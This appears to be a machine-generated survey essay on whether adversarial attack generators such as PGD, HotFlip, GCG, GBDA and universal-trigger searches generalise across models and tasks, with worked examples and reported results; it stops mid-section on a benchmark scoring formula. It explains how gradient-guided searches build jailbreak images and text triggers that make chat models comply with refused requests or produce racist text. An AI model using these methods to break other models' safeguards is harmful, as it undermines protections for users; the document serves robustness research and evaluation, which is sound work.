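# Do Automated Adversarial Attack Generators Generalise Beyond the Task They Were Designed For?

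## What it means for an attack generator to generalise

Machine-learning models sometimes fail on adversarial inputs, which are inputs built to make them fail. An image classifier may change a photograph's label after its pixel values shift by amounts too small for a person to see. A program that sorts news stories by topic may move a story from world news to science because one letter has changed. People can write adversarial inputs by hand, but since about 2013 a large research literature has developed on algorithms that search for them.

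An attack generator is an algorithm that produces inputs meant to make a model fail. Developers and outside evaluators use generators to measure robustness, which is how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to break it. Most generators were designed for one model and one task, and later users assume that they work on others too. It is hard to tell from the literature whether they do, partly because the word "attack" often refers to both the algorithm and the input it produces.

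### The generator as a function

Written as a function, a generator takes four things and returns one:

adversarial input = A(model, objective, constraint, budget)

The model is the system under test. Many generators need white-box access to it, meaning access to its weights and gradients. The objective is the number the generator minimises, usually a loss such as the negative log-probability of a chosen output. The constraint defines the allowed inputs, such as all images within a small distance of the original, or all strings of at most ten tokens (the words and word-pieces that a language model reads). The compute budget limits the number of model queries or arithmetic operations.

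*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines an attack on images as an optimisation problem. The generator looks for a perturbation δ that minimises the loss L(x + δ, y), where x is the original image and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. The size of δ must not exceed a limit ε, and all pixels must keep legal values. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework that puts many text-search algorithms behind one interface, defines the problem almost identically for text. The generator picks a short token sequence, called a trigger, from an allowed set to minimise the loss summed over all the inputs supplied. The trigger sits between a fixed prefix and a fixed suffix.

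A setting is one combination of model, prompt, objective, input constraint and defence. A generator generalises if its algorithm, run from scratch with the same configuration, succeeds in settings that nobody used to design it.

Success is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the number of attempts that a judge counts as successful divided by the total number of attempts. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another model. The rule is simpler for images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of test images for which the attack misleads the model with a perturbation no larger than ε, so the rate depends on ε and rises as ε grows.

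*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack's success rate depends on how it was measured as well as on the algorithm. Suppose one method scores 0.65 on a system and another scores 0.40. The judge approved a larger share of the first method's attempts, but to conclude that the first method is better in general, we have to generalise from those attempts to a wider population of goals and conditions, much as researchers generalise from a drug trial's participants to future patients. If the two rates rest on different goals, different numbers of tries or different judges, they estimate different quantities, and more data will not make them comparable.

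### Why evaluators want one that works widely

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the generator is too weak to find an adversarial input that exists. The result looks the same in both cases, and someone who has just built a defence has an incentive to conclude that the model is robust.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test that distinguishes a weak attack from a robust defence. They keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last. Around an image, they sample some points well inside the allowed region and others on its edge, then train a new final layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Each edge point is therefore an adversarial input for the modified classifier. They then run the original attack on this classifier. If the attack finds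 no adversarial input, it was too weak to support any claim about the original defence. They also run a random search with about as many queries to check whether the adversarial inputs were too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They describe all thirteen evaluations as weak, so the result measures how many weak evaluations the test catches, not how common weak evaluations are. For this section, their most important remark is the more general one that an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces.

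The same ambiguity arose with text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports that two token-search algorithms, ARCA and GBDA, had little success in making a safety-trained chat model produce toxic words. To find out whether the chat model was robust or the algorithms were weak, the researchers built harmless test cases on GPT-2, an older language model. They used brute force to find contexts in which GPT-2 emitted a very unlikely next token, so every case had a known solution, and then tested whether each algorithm could find one. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the cases and GBDA 3.1 per cent.

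According to the same work, both algorithms "largely succeed at the tasks that they were originally designed for". The new task was harder because fixed text separated the tokens that the algorithm controlled from the output it had to influence. An evaluator who assumed that ARCA would work on the new task because it had worked on earlier ones would have called the chat model robust without evidence. GPT-2 is far smaller than current systems, and stronger text algorithms appeared within the year, but an evaluator could just as easily make the same mistake with a new model and a new algorithm.

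### A finished input that travels, and an algorithm that does

An attack generator can generalise in two senses. The first is transfer, where an input optimised on model P also works, unchanged, on model Q. The second is generality, where running the algorithm from scratch on Q finds an input that works on Q, possibly a completely different one.

Generality and transfer are different: a generator may find new attacks on a model that its old attacks don't fool, or fail on a model that they do. Suppose a sentiment classifier, a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, has wrongly learned to treat the word "Tuesday" as negative. A generator finds this flaw and adds "Tuesday" to a glowing review. The altered review has no effect on a second classifier, whose flaw concerns the word "window", but the generator soon finds that flaw when run again. A third classifier shares the "Tuesday"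 flaw but rounds its scores to whole numbers before reporting them. The old review still works on it, but a generator that relies on gradients fails, because a tiny change in the input almost never changes a rounded score and the gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. They optimised images to make the models comply with requests that they should refuse. They attacked 30 of the models individually, and the optimisation succeeded on every one in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language component had gone through safety training. An image optimised against one model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision or language component.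 Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

Images did transfer between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data, an image built for one raised the other's score for harmful compliance from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the model it was built for. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought the score near its maximum for most targets. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that their failure to find broad transfer does not prove it impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported markedly better transfer with a changed objective, and attributes the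 earlier failures to images that overfitted the model used to build them. There was already strong evidence of generality in 2024, at least across models of this type.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports the opposite case, in image classifiers trained on adversarial inputs as a defence. It used a generator that takes a single gradient step and measured the error it caused on 10,000 test images. On an undefended Inception v3 network, as one would expect, images generated using that network caused more error (69.6 per cent) than images generated using a different network (at most 43.8 per cent). On the defended version of Inception v3, images generated using the defended network itself caused less error (26.6 per cent) than images generated using an undefended network (36.3 per cent). A second defended network showed the same reversal, with 21.4 per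 cent against 31.0 per cent.

Training had bent the loss surface sharply around each image, so the gradient at the image no longer pointed towards inputs that would fool the network, even though it was larger on average than on the ordinary network. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient improved the attack considerably, and slower generators that take many steps already worked against such networks. One particular algorithm had therefore failed to generalise to a model that still had plenty of adversarial inputs.

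A third term that causes confusion is "universal", which describes a single trigger or perturbation that works on many different inputs to one model. The images in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues were universal, since each worked across many prompts, but they did not transfer.

### Five ways a setting can change

A claim of generality means little until it names the change that the generator survived.

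| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New prompt | The model and the goal stay the same, but the surrounding text differs, or the trigger sits elsewhere in it |
| New model | Another classifier or chat model of the same type, with different weights or training data |
| New task or objective | From flipping a sentiment label to making a question-answering model choose a wrong answer |
| New kind of model or domain | From a chat model to a search engine's document encoder, or from pixels to tokens |
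| New defence | The developer adds a filter, a preprocessing step or protective training |

A new prompt can sharply reduce an attack's success, even though it seems the mildest change in the table. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ARCA succeeded 61 per cent of the time on LLaMA when its tokens were placed after the user's question, but only 2 per cent when they were placed before it. On GPT-2, the same change lowered the success rate from 84 to 67 per cent, so the effect of a new prompt depends on the model.

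An attack selected for its results on one model may do poorly on new ones. Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average performance over a varied set of models, because a ranking based on a single model could favour an attack that suits only that model.

In principle, one can adapt an attack generator to a new task by changing the loss and keeping the search the same. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, call the loss the only task-specific part of their algorithm. Ben-Tov and Sharif extend this idea by dividing every text attack into a model, a loss, an optimiser and a set of inputs, each of which can be replaced largely independently of the others. They also observe that researchers seldom use this flexibility. People who attack document-search systems mostly still use older and weaker optimisers, although the search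 problem is the same as in attacks on chat models.

Defences differ from everything else in the table because they are designed to resist attacks. Pintor and colleagues describe evaluators who faced a defence with a component that gradients could not pass through. The evaluators removed the component, attacked what was left, and applied the result to the full system, which amounts to a transfer attack. The alternative is an adaptive attack, which is rebuilt for the particular defence, so its success is no longer evidence about the original algorithm.

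### Following the gradient on an image

Most of the generators discussed here use gradient-guided search. A gradient gives, for every number in the input, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Pixels can take almost any value, so a generator can use the gradient to adjust them directly.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image or a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves each pixel a small fixed distance α in the direction that lowers the loss. It then projects the result by moving any pixel that has gone beyond the allowed limit back to that limit. PGD repeats these two steps until the budget runs out.

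new image = Project(old image − α · sign(gradient))

Take an image of only two pixels, both at 0.50, with a rule that neither may move by more than 0.10, and a step of 0.06. Suppose that the loss falls when the left pixel gets brighter and the right one darker. One step gives 0.56 and 0.44. Another would give 0.62 and 0.38, which breaks the rule, so projection returns the image to 0.60 and 0.40. If the gradient keeps its signs, the search has reached a corner of the allowed region and stays there. (Many papers write a plus sign in the formula, because they raise the loss of the correct label instead of lowering the loss of a wrong one.)

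In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. The runs ended in many different places, but their final loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would find much better solutions, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. This claim of generality has lasted well in practice, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the evidence covers only image classifiers whose gradients carry useful information, and Mądry and colleagues allowed that better solutions might exist in isolated spots that gradients do not reveal.

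Pintor and colleagues identify six reasons PGD can fail that have little to do with the model's robustness. A component of the model may block the gradient, or randomness may make the gradient useless. The search may stop before converging because it has too few iterations or a badly chosen step size. The search may also settle in a flat region that contains no adversarial input. The evaluator may have optimised against a simplified copy of the defence. The sixth reason is a programming fault. PGD in the four most-used software libraries returned the final point of the search even when that point had failed and an earlier one had succeeded, so comparisons across models using those libraries were affected by the fault as well as the algorithm.

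### Following the gradient through text

The generator can change a token only by replacing it with another from a fixed vocabulary, not by shifting it by a small amount such as 0.06. Trying every replacement takes a lot of computation. With ten positions and 50,000 tokens, there are about half a million single swaps, and each needs a forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before it does anything else, and in most later work that list is the token's embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) are then enough to estimate the effect of every swap at once:

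estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this to raise the loss of the correct label, so they looked for the largest positive value. A generator that lowers the loss of a chosen output selects the most negative value instead.

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly, so its estimate can be inaccurate for a swap, which is often a large change. Later algorithms therefore use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one to get its true loss. *AutoPrompt* (2020) uses this two-stage method for the harmless task of finding prompt wording that helps a language model give correct answers. It requires one forward pass per shortlisted candidate.

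To illustrate the rule, suppose a sentiment classifier uses embeddings of two numbers. The review is positive, and the generator may change one filler word. The objective is the negative log-probability of the label "negative", to which the classifier initially gives a probability of 20 per cent. The filler word has the embedding (1, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). The candidate (0, 1) differs from the old embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimate is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5.

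| Candidate embedding | Difference from old | Estimated change in loss | True change | Probability of "negative" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.9 | about 49% |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | −2.0 | −0.2 | about 24% |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | +0.4 | about 13% |

The swap (1, 2) is the best according to the estimate. A shortlist of two keeps (1, 2) and (0, 1) and drops (2, 0), a swap that would make matters worse. The re-check then reverses the order of the two that remain. Swap (1, 2) barely helps, because the loss curves on the way there, while (0, 1) raises the probability to almost one half. With a shortlist of one, the generator would have checked only (1, 2) and chosen it. How much the re-check matters depends on how curved the loss is, which varies between models, so a shortlist length that works well for one model may be too short for another.

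Many published algorithms are small variations on this loop. Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of inputs to find a trigger that works on all of them, and they keep several promising triggers at once. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses AutoPrompt to study relations between words and rejects any candidate that does not improve the current loss.

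*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the variant that later work uses as a baseline. At each step, AutoPrompt considers replacements at only one position in the trigger. GCG shortlists replacements for every position, samples randomly from the combined shortlists, computes the true loss for each sampled swap, and makes the best one. On a test of whether a chat model would produce a set string exactly, GCG succeeded 88 per cent of the time and AutoPrompt 25 per cent. Zou and colleagues, who call the difference between the methods seemingly minor, report a large advantage for GCG even with the same number of forward passes per step. They ran the comparison in the setting for which they built GCG, so it shows how much a detail of the search can matter, but not whether it matters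 as much elsewhere.

In HotFlip's first experiments, the search rule carried over easily from characters to words, but it found far fewer adversarial inputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped characters in news stories and fooled a topic classifier on more than 90 per cent of the texts they tried, even counting only errors that the classifier made with at least 0.9 confidence. They then swapped whole words in film reviews, requiring each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps they obtained 41 adversarial inputs, 2 per cent of the correctly classified reviews. They attributed the low yield to the strict constraints, which left few swaps to choose from, although the model and task had also changed.

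### Choices that a designer can tune without noticing

The definition of generality requires a fresh run with unchanged settings, a condition that is easy to break by accident. A designer may try a value, see a poor result, try another, and then report the value that worked. That value carries information about the setting in which the designer tested it. If the algorithm instead sets the value by a fixed rule, the rule is part of the generator and carries over to the next model.

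Step size is the clearest example for images. If the step is too small, the iterations run out before the search is finished, and two published defences looked stronger than they were because their evaluators ran PGD for only 7 and 10 steps. The nearest counterpart in text is trigger length, which Wallace and colleagues choose by hand before the search, balancing effectiveness against the risk that somebody notices the trigger. Length can change results considerably. On the GPT-2 test cases with guaranteed solutions, ARCA's pass rate rose from 11.1 to 30.6 per cent when the researchers gave it ten times as many tokens.

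The starting point seems to matter less, at least where researchers have tested it. Wallace and colleagues started with one common word repeated and found that more elaborate starts performed about the same. Mądry and colleagues saw similar final losses from all their random starts. Both results come from well-behaved loss surfaces, but on the defended networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, a small random displacement at the start made the attack much stronger.

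The choice of target output is subtler. Broad misbehaviour is hard to express as a loss, so designers usually target a short opening phrase for the reply and hope the model will continue in the same way. Whether it does depends on the model. In a handful of cases in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, the chat model Vicuna produced the target word, then added that it had been joking or that such language was improper. These attacks met the generator's objective without producing the behaviour the designer wanted.

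The prompt template, the fixed text that a chat application wraps around the user's message, can also make a generator fail in a way that is easy to miss. ARCA was designed for an attacker who controls the tokens directly before the model's reply, but chat applications insert their own marker there, which the user cannot change.

The last component is the judge, which determines the score but is not part of the search. The toxicity study counted any reply containing a listed word as a success, so it counted Vicuna's retractions too. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a written policy, and point out that the judge often approximates it poorly. They also show that the success rate depends on how a study combines repeated tries. A team that samples many replies to each prompt and scores only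 the best will report a higher rate than a team that scores a single reply, even with the same generator and model.

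## One search rule applied to several language tasks

Wallace and colleagues (2019) used one gradient-guided search rule, based on HotFlip's estimate, to look for universal triggers in sentiment analysis, natural-language inference, reading comprehension and text generation. They adapted the idea of a universal trigger from work on images.

### Fitting one change to a whole dataset

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's label when added to almost any photograph. A pattern v counts as universal if it meets two conditions:

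size of v ≤ ξ, and P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is an image drawn at random, ξ limits the pattern's size and so its visibility, and 1 − δ is the share of images on which the pattern must fool the classifier. The algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. When the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would fool the classifier, adds it to the pattern, and projects the total back inside the size limit.

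Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to fit a pattern for each of six networks, with the same size limit for all six, and tested the patterns on 50,000 other images. The patterns changed the network's label for between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of the new images. When they applied a pattern to a network it was not built for, the rate fell to between 39.2 and 74.0 per cent. Running the algorithm again for each network therefore changed more labels than reusing another network's pattern in every case.

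Wallace and colleagues wrote the same idea as an objective for text:

trigger = argmin over t of E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ], with x drawn from the dataset

The model f receives the trigger t joined to an input x, and L is the loss for the wrong output ỹ that the attacker wants. E is the average over the dataset.

Averaging the loss across examples favours triggers that work on many inputs. Suppose trigger A raises the probability of "negative" to 0.9 on two film reviews but leaves it at 0.1 on a third, while trigger B raises it to 0.6 on all three. The average negative log-probability is 0.84 for A and 0.51 for B, so the search selects B, which flips the prediction on every review.

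### Four tasks and what changed between them

For sentiment analysis, Wallace and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They banned openly emotional words from the search, because otherwise it could simply add praise to a bad review. Three added words cut the network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent, and another three cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent.

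In natural-language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took pairs from SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and added one word to each hypothesis. They searched for the word using the averaged gradients of two models and kept a third model out of the search. Each of the five best words for entailment pairs reduced accuracy from about 90 per cent to below 2 per cent on all three models. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points.

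The reading-comprehension models answered questions by selecting a span of text from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues planted a false answer in the paragraph and optimised the words around it, with a separate trigger for each type of question. They counted a success only if the model returned the planted answer exactly. On BiDAF, a deliberately simple 2017 model, the triggers succeeded on 31.6 per cent of "why" questions and between 44.0 and 48.3 per cent of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Without the optimised words, the planted answer succeeded on 0.6 per cent of "why" questions and at most 28.6 per cent of the other types. The abstract's figure of 72 per cent for "why" questions matches a result on a different model, for which the researchers had shortened the trigger by repeatedly querying that model.

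For text generation, the goal was to find a trigger that would make the smallest public version of GPT-2 write racist text. Of 100 outputs labelled by hand, 63 were explicitly racist. The same trigger produced explicit racism in 58 of 100 outputs from a version of GPT-2 about three times as large.

These percentages can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because success was judged by a wrong label in two tasks, by an exact match in another and by a human reader in the last. The settings also differed.

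| Task | What the loss rewards | Trigger length | Replacements shortlisted per position | Partial triggers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, word-based model | The wrong label | Three words | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, character-based model | The wrong label | One word of four characters | 20 | 3 |
| Natural-language inference | The wrong label | One word | 40 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension | The start and end of the planted answer | About ten tokens, including the answer | 20 | 5 |
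| Text generation | A set of target texts | Six word-pieces | 100 | 1 |

The starting tokens also varied, with "the" repeated for words and "a" repeated for characters and word-pieces. Keeping several partial triggers during the search brought little or no gain in classification but substantially improved the reading-comprehension attack, so an evaluator who reused the word-based sentiment settings there would have underestimated how well the search rule worked. Wallace and colleagues kept all the numerical settings small because they had few graphics processors, and they expected larger values to do better.

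The researchers chose the planted answers and wrote thirty target statements for GPT-2 by hand. They also had to recompute how GPT-2's tokeniser split the trigger after each swap. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed the method again, although it stayed within sentiment analysis. To get triggers that read more like natural phrases, it filtered candidates by part of speech and added a loss term that penalises improbable wording. The resulting triggers reduced accuracy to as low as 4 per cent on positive reviews and 12 per cent on negative ones.

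### How much of the success belongs to the datasets

Wallace and colleagues attribute much of their success on SNLI to how crowd workers wrote the dataset's hypotheses. The workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "not" and "never" became clues to the contradiction label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone could often predict the label, although the task is to compare the hypothesis with the premise.

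To check whether triggers exploit these clues, Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

PMI is zero when the word and the label are unrelated, and it grows as they occur together more often than they would by chance. If 96 per cent of the hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, and contradictions make up a third of the data, the word's PMI with that label is log(0.96 / 0.333), or about 1.06.

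All ten listed trigger words that pushed models towards "contradiction" ranked above the 97th percentile for that label. For "neutral", eight of ten ranked above the 98th. Only five of the ten words aimed at "entailment" ranked above the 95th, and the entailment triggers mostly failed. The researchers suspect that models choose entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot create that overlap for every premise.

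A simpler experiment weakens the case for the algorithm even more. Without any gradient search, the researchers added the words with the highest PMI for contradiction to entailment hypotheses. Three such words cut one model's accuracy to between 1.45 and 3.77 per cent, compared with between 0.06 and 1.07 per cent for the best words from the gradient search. On this task, counting words in the training data was almost as effective as searching with the model's gradients.

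Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, added a control with random words. They found triggers on an older model and tried them on ELECTRA, a later model also trained on SNLI. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90.2 to 25.8 per cent with the triggers and to 71.2 per cent with random words. After further training on 6,000 examples, half containing triggers, ELECTRA's accuracy on the attacked entailment pairs returned to 90.1 per cent. This supports the dataset explanation, but they did not run the generator again on the repaired model to see whether it would find new triggers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their generator again after a similar repair of an image network, and the new pattern still fooled the network on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent.

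Moving to a new dataset may not remove the confusion. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72 per cent on SNLI and 88 per cent on examples written by GPT-4, so GPT-4 appears to have reproduced the crowd workers' habits. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again found that negative words were among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. A trigger could therefore work on both datasets because they share a flaw.

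The reading-comprehension results are harder to explain by word statistics alone. Wallace and colleagues made twenty triggers per question type from words that often appear near answers of that type. The best of the twenty succeeded on none of the "why" questions and on 19.9 to 29.1 per cent of the other types, well below the rates for triggers found by gradient search. Some tokens in the gradient-found triggers never appear near such answers in the data. The models did have a general weakness, though. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 96 per cent of "why" questions and on all the others, so BiDAF was largely selecting text that resembled a date, a place or a person. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, a 2022 case study, reports that words chosen from training-data statistics worked as triggers against a classifier of unfair contract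 clauses, but less well than gradient-found ones.

Success on several tasks is therefore stronger evidence for a search rule when a gradient-free attack that needs little compute fails on the same tasks. By that standard, the reading-comprehension result is stronger evidence than the SNLI result, even though its success rates are lower.

### Searching over probabilities instead of tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) made a broader claim in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, calling their method, GBDA, the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. GBDA is one of the two algorithms that did so badly on the GPT-2 test cases with known solutions.

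HotFlip and its successors swap tokens in a single token sequence. GBDA instead keeps a table of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns each row into probabilities, so the table describes a distribution over whole texts. The search adjusts the scores to lower the average loss of texts drawn from that distribution.

Gradients cannot pass through the step of drawing a token, so during the search GBDA gives the model a blend of token embeddings, weighted by probability. Suppose a position holds "film" with probability 0.9 and "movie" with probability 0.1, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The blend is (0.9, 0.1). If, according to the gradient, a larger second number would lower the loss, the search shifts probability towards "movie". Random noise and a temperature setting keep each blend close to a single real token.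 When the search ends, GBDA draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the model misclassifies.

These attacks are not universal. GBDA rewrites one text at a time and tries to preserve its meaning, so its loss has three parts:

total loss = attack loss + λ₁ · unnatural wording + λ₂ · change in meaning

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on two topic-classification datasets, two sentiment datasets and one inference dataset, using 1,000 texts for each. The models were GPT-2, BERT and XLM, all small by current standards. Their accuracy was between 76 and 99 per cent before the attack. GBDA reduced it to below 8 per cent in every case except when it rewrote the premise in the inference task, which left accuracy between 10.6 and 13.5 per cent. Human annotators who saw an altered and an unaltered review side by side picked the altered one 76 per cent of the time, so the changes were easier to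 notice than the meaning constraint was supposed to allow.

Guo and colleagues kept the learning rate, number of steps and weight on natural wording constant, but used cross-validation on held-out data to choose λ₂ from a tenfold range and the required margin of misclassification from three values. This keeps the test texts out of the tuning, but it still fits the attack to data from the tasks under test. If cross-validation is part of the generator, anyone who applies the generator to a new task has to repeat it, and the compute budget should count it.

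GBDA's scope was also narrower than "general-purpose" suggests. All five datasets are for classification, and it can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. Guo and colleagues called the method only "potentially applicable" to any model that predicts token sequences.

### One optimiser for better prompts and for attacks

*Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) combines GBDA's table of scores with GCG's greedy selection. Its optimiser, SGCG, picks one position at random, adjusts that position's scores along the gradient, and draws a new token. It keeps the change only if the resulting loss is lower than those of its recent attempts. The scores carry information from earlier gradients, which GCG discards after each step.

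SGCG's first task was to improve prompts by finding up to twenty tokens that help a language model classify texts correctly, given 16 examples per class. Across six datasets, SGCG beat GCG by an average of 1.1 percentage points on GPT-2 Large and matched it on OPT-350M, another small model. Its largest gain was on DBPedia, a topic-classification dataset, where GPT-2 Large reached 70.8 per cent with SGCG and 67.0 with GCG.

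For the attacks, Wang and colleagues changed the optimiser's loss and target to try to make Vicuna and Llama-2 produce a fixed output. The targets were random tokens or an irrelevant sentence, so the test measured control over the output without involving harmful content.

| Forced output | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, SGCG | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random token | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
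| Three random tokens | 45.8% | 52.2% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 76.9% | 80.8% | 72.3% | 80.8% |

Both optimisers thus worked for both purposes, with SGCG usually somewhat ahead. But the models changed along with the task, so the results cannot separate their effects. Forcing an output requires only a low loss, whereas a good prompt must also work on texts outside its small training set. When Wang and colleagues removed the greedy rule on OPT-350M, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 68.1 per cent on Amazon reviews but rose from 71.9 to 74.4 per cent on IMDB film reviews, which they attribute to overfitting by the greedy version.

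Wang and colleagues describe a single configuration for SGCG, mostly inherited from GCG, which is closer to a fixed algorithm than the task-by-task settings of Wallace and colleagues. They also warn that SGCG is sensitive to its settings and needs careful tuning, and that its performance on other tasks is uncertain. All three groups showed that researchers can adapt a search rule to a different goal by changing its loss, but none of them finished tuning an algorithm and then ran it unchanged on a task chosen afterwards. Someone with a new task would still have to choose the trigger length, the size of the shortlist or the weights in the loss, without knowing how much a poor choice would weaken the attack.

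## Image attacks re-run on many models and moved between tasks

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, is the largest direct test of whether attack generators for image classifiers keep working when the model changes. It re-runs 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks with the same compute limit. Most of these attacks exist in several versions because library developers often reimplement published algorithms. AttackBench includes 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. It reports more than 800 configurations, although the runs it itemises add up to 650.

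### Nine networks and one query limit

Five of the networks classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and four classify larger photographs from ImageNet. Each group includes one undefended network. Of the four defended CIFAR-10 networks, two had some form of adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs), one was trained in a way that allows a mathematical proof of robustness to small changes, and one obscures its gradients. All three defended ImageNet networks had adversarial training. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label.

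Cinà and colleagues ran each implementation with its default settings, except that they shortened one attack to fit the limit. This comes close to the test that generality requires, a fresh run with unchanged settings. But the networks were not clearly held-out. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the usual datasets in this field, so designers probably chose many of the defaults on similar networks, and members of the AttackBench team had designed two of the leading attacks, σ-zero and DDN. To save computation, the team also dropped some implementations from the ImageNet runs because they had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which could have excluded an attack that suits only large images.

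AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting every forward pass and every backward pass as one query. This is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps of one forward and one backward pass each. Limiting steps instead would favour attacks that restart several times or search for good settings as they run, because they use more queries per step. AttackBench counts the passes with a wrapper around the network, which avoids editing the attacks' code. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack finishes without crashing but makes no further progress.

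Attacks that use the same number of queries can take different amounts of time. In one ImageNet comparison, the APGD attack took about three times as long as PDPGD while using fewer queries. A later comparison of text optimisers counts arithmetic operations instead.

The wrapper also keeps the successful adversarial input closest to the original image from the whole search. If an attack finds an adversarial input at distance 0.5 but finishes at 0.8, AttackBench records 0.5, which avoids the last-input fault that Pintor and colleagues described. This makes the comparison of algorithms fairer, but the same library code may perform worse outside AttackBench than its score suggests.

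### Scoring an attack against the best result on each image

Some attacks, such as PGD, look for an adversarial input within a fixed perturbation limit ε, while others look for the smallest perturbation that works. To put both kinds on one scale, AttackBench runs each fixed-limit attack repeatedly to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has bracketed that value, then narrows the bracket. The runs share a single budget of 2,000 queries.

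The score is based on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly when the attack may change each one by up to ε. At ε = 0 this is the network's ordinary (clean) accuracy, and it falls as ε grows. A better attack gives a smaller area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, because that area is the average size of the perturbation the attack needed. The average counts zero for images that the network already mislabels and the upper limit of ε for images on which the attack fails.

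Nobody knows the smallest possible perturbation for each image, so Cinà and colleagues substitute the smallest that any attack in the benchmark found. These per-image records define an imaginary best ensemble. The upper limit, ε₀, is the perturbation size at which the ensemble's curve reaches zero. An attack's local optimality, its score on one network, is:

local optimality = (clean accuracy · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (clean accuracy · ε₀ − area for the best ensemble)

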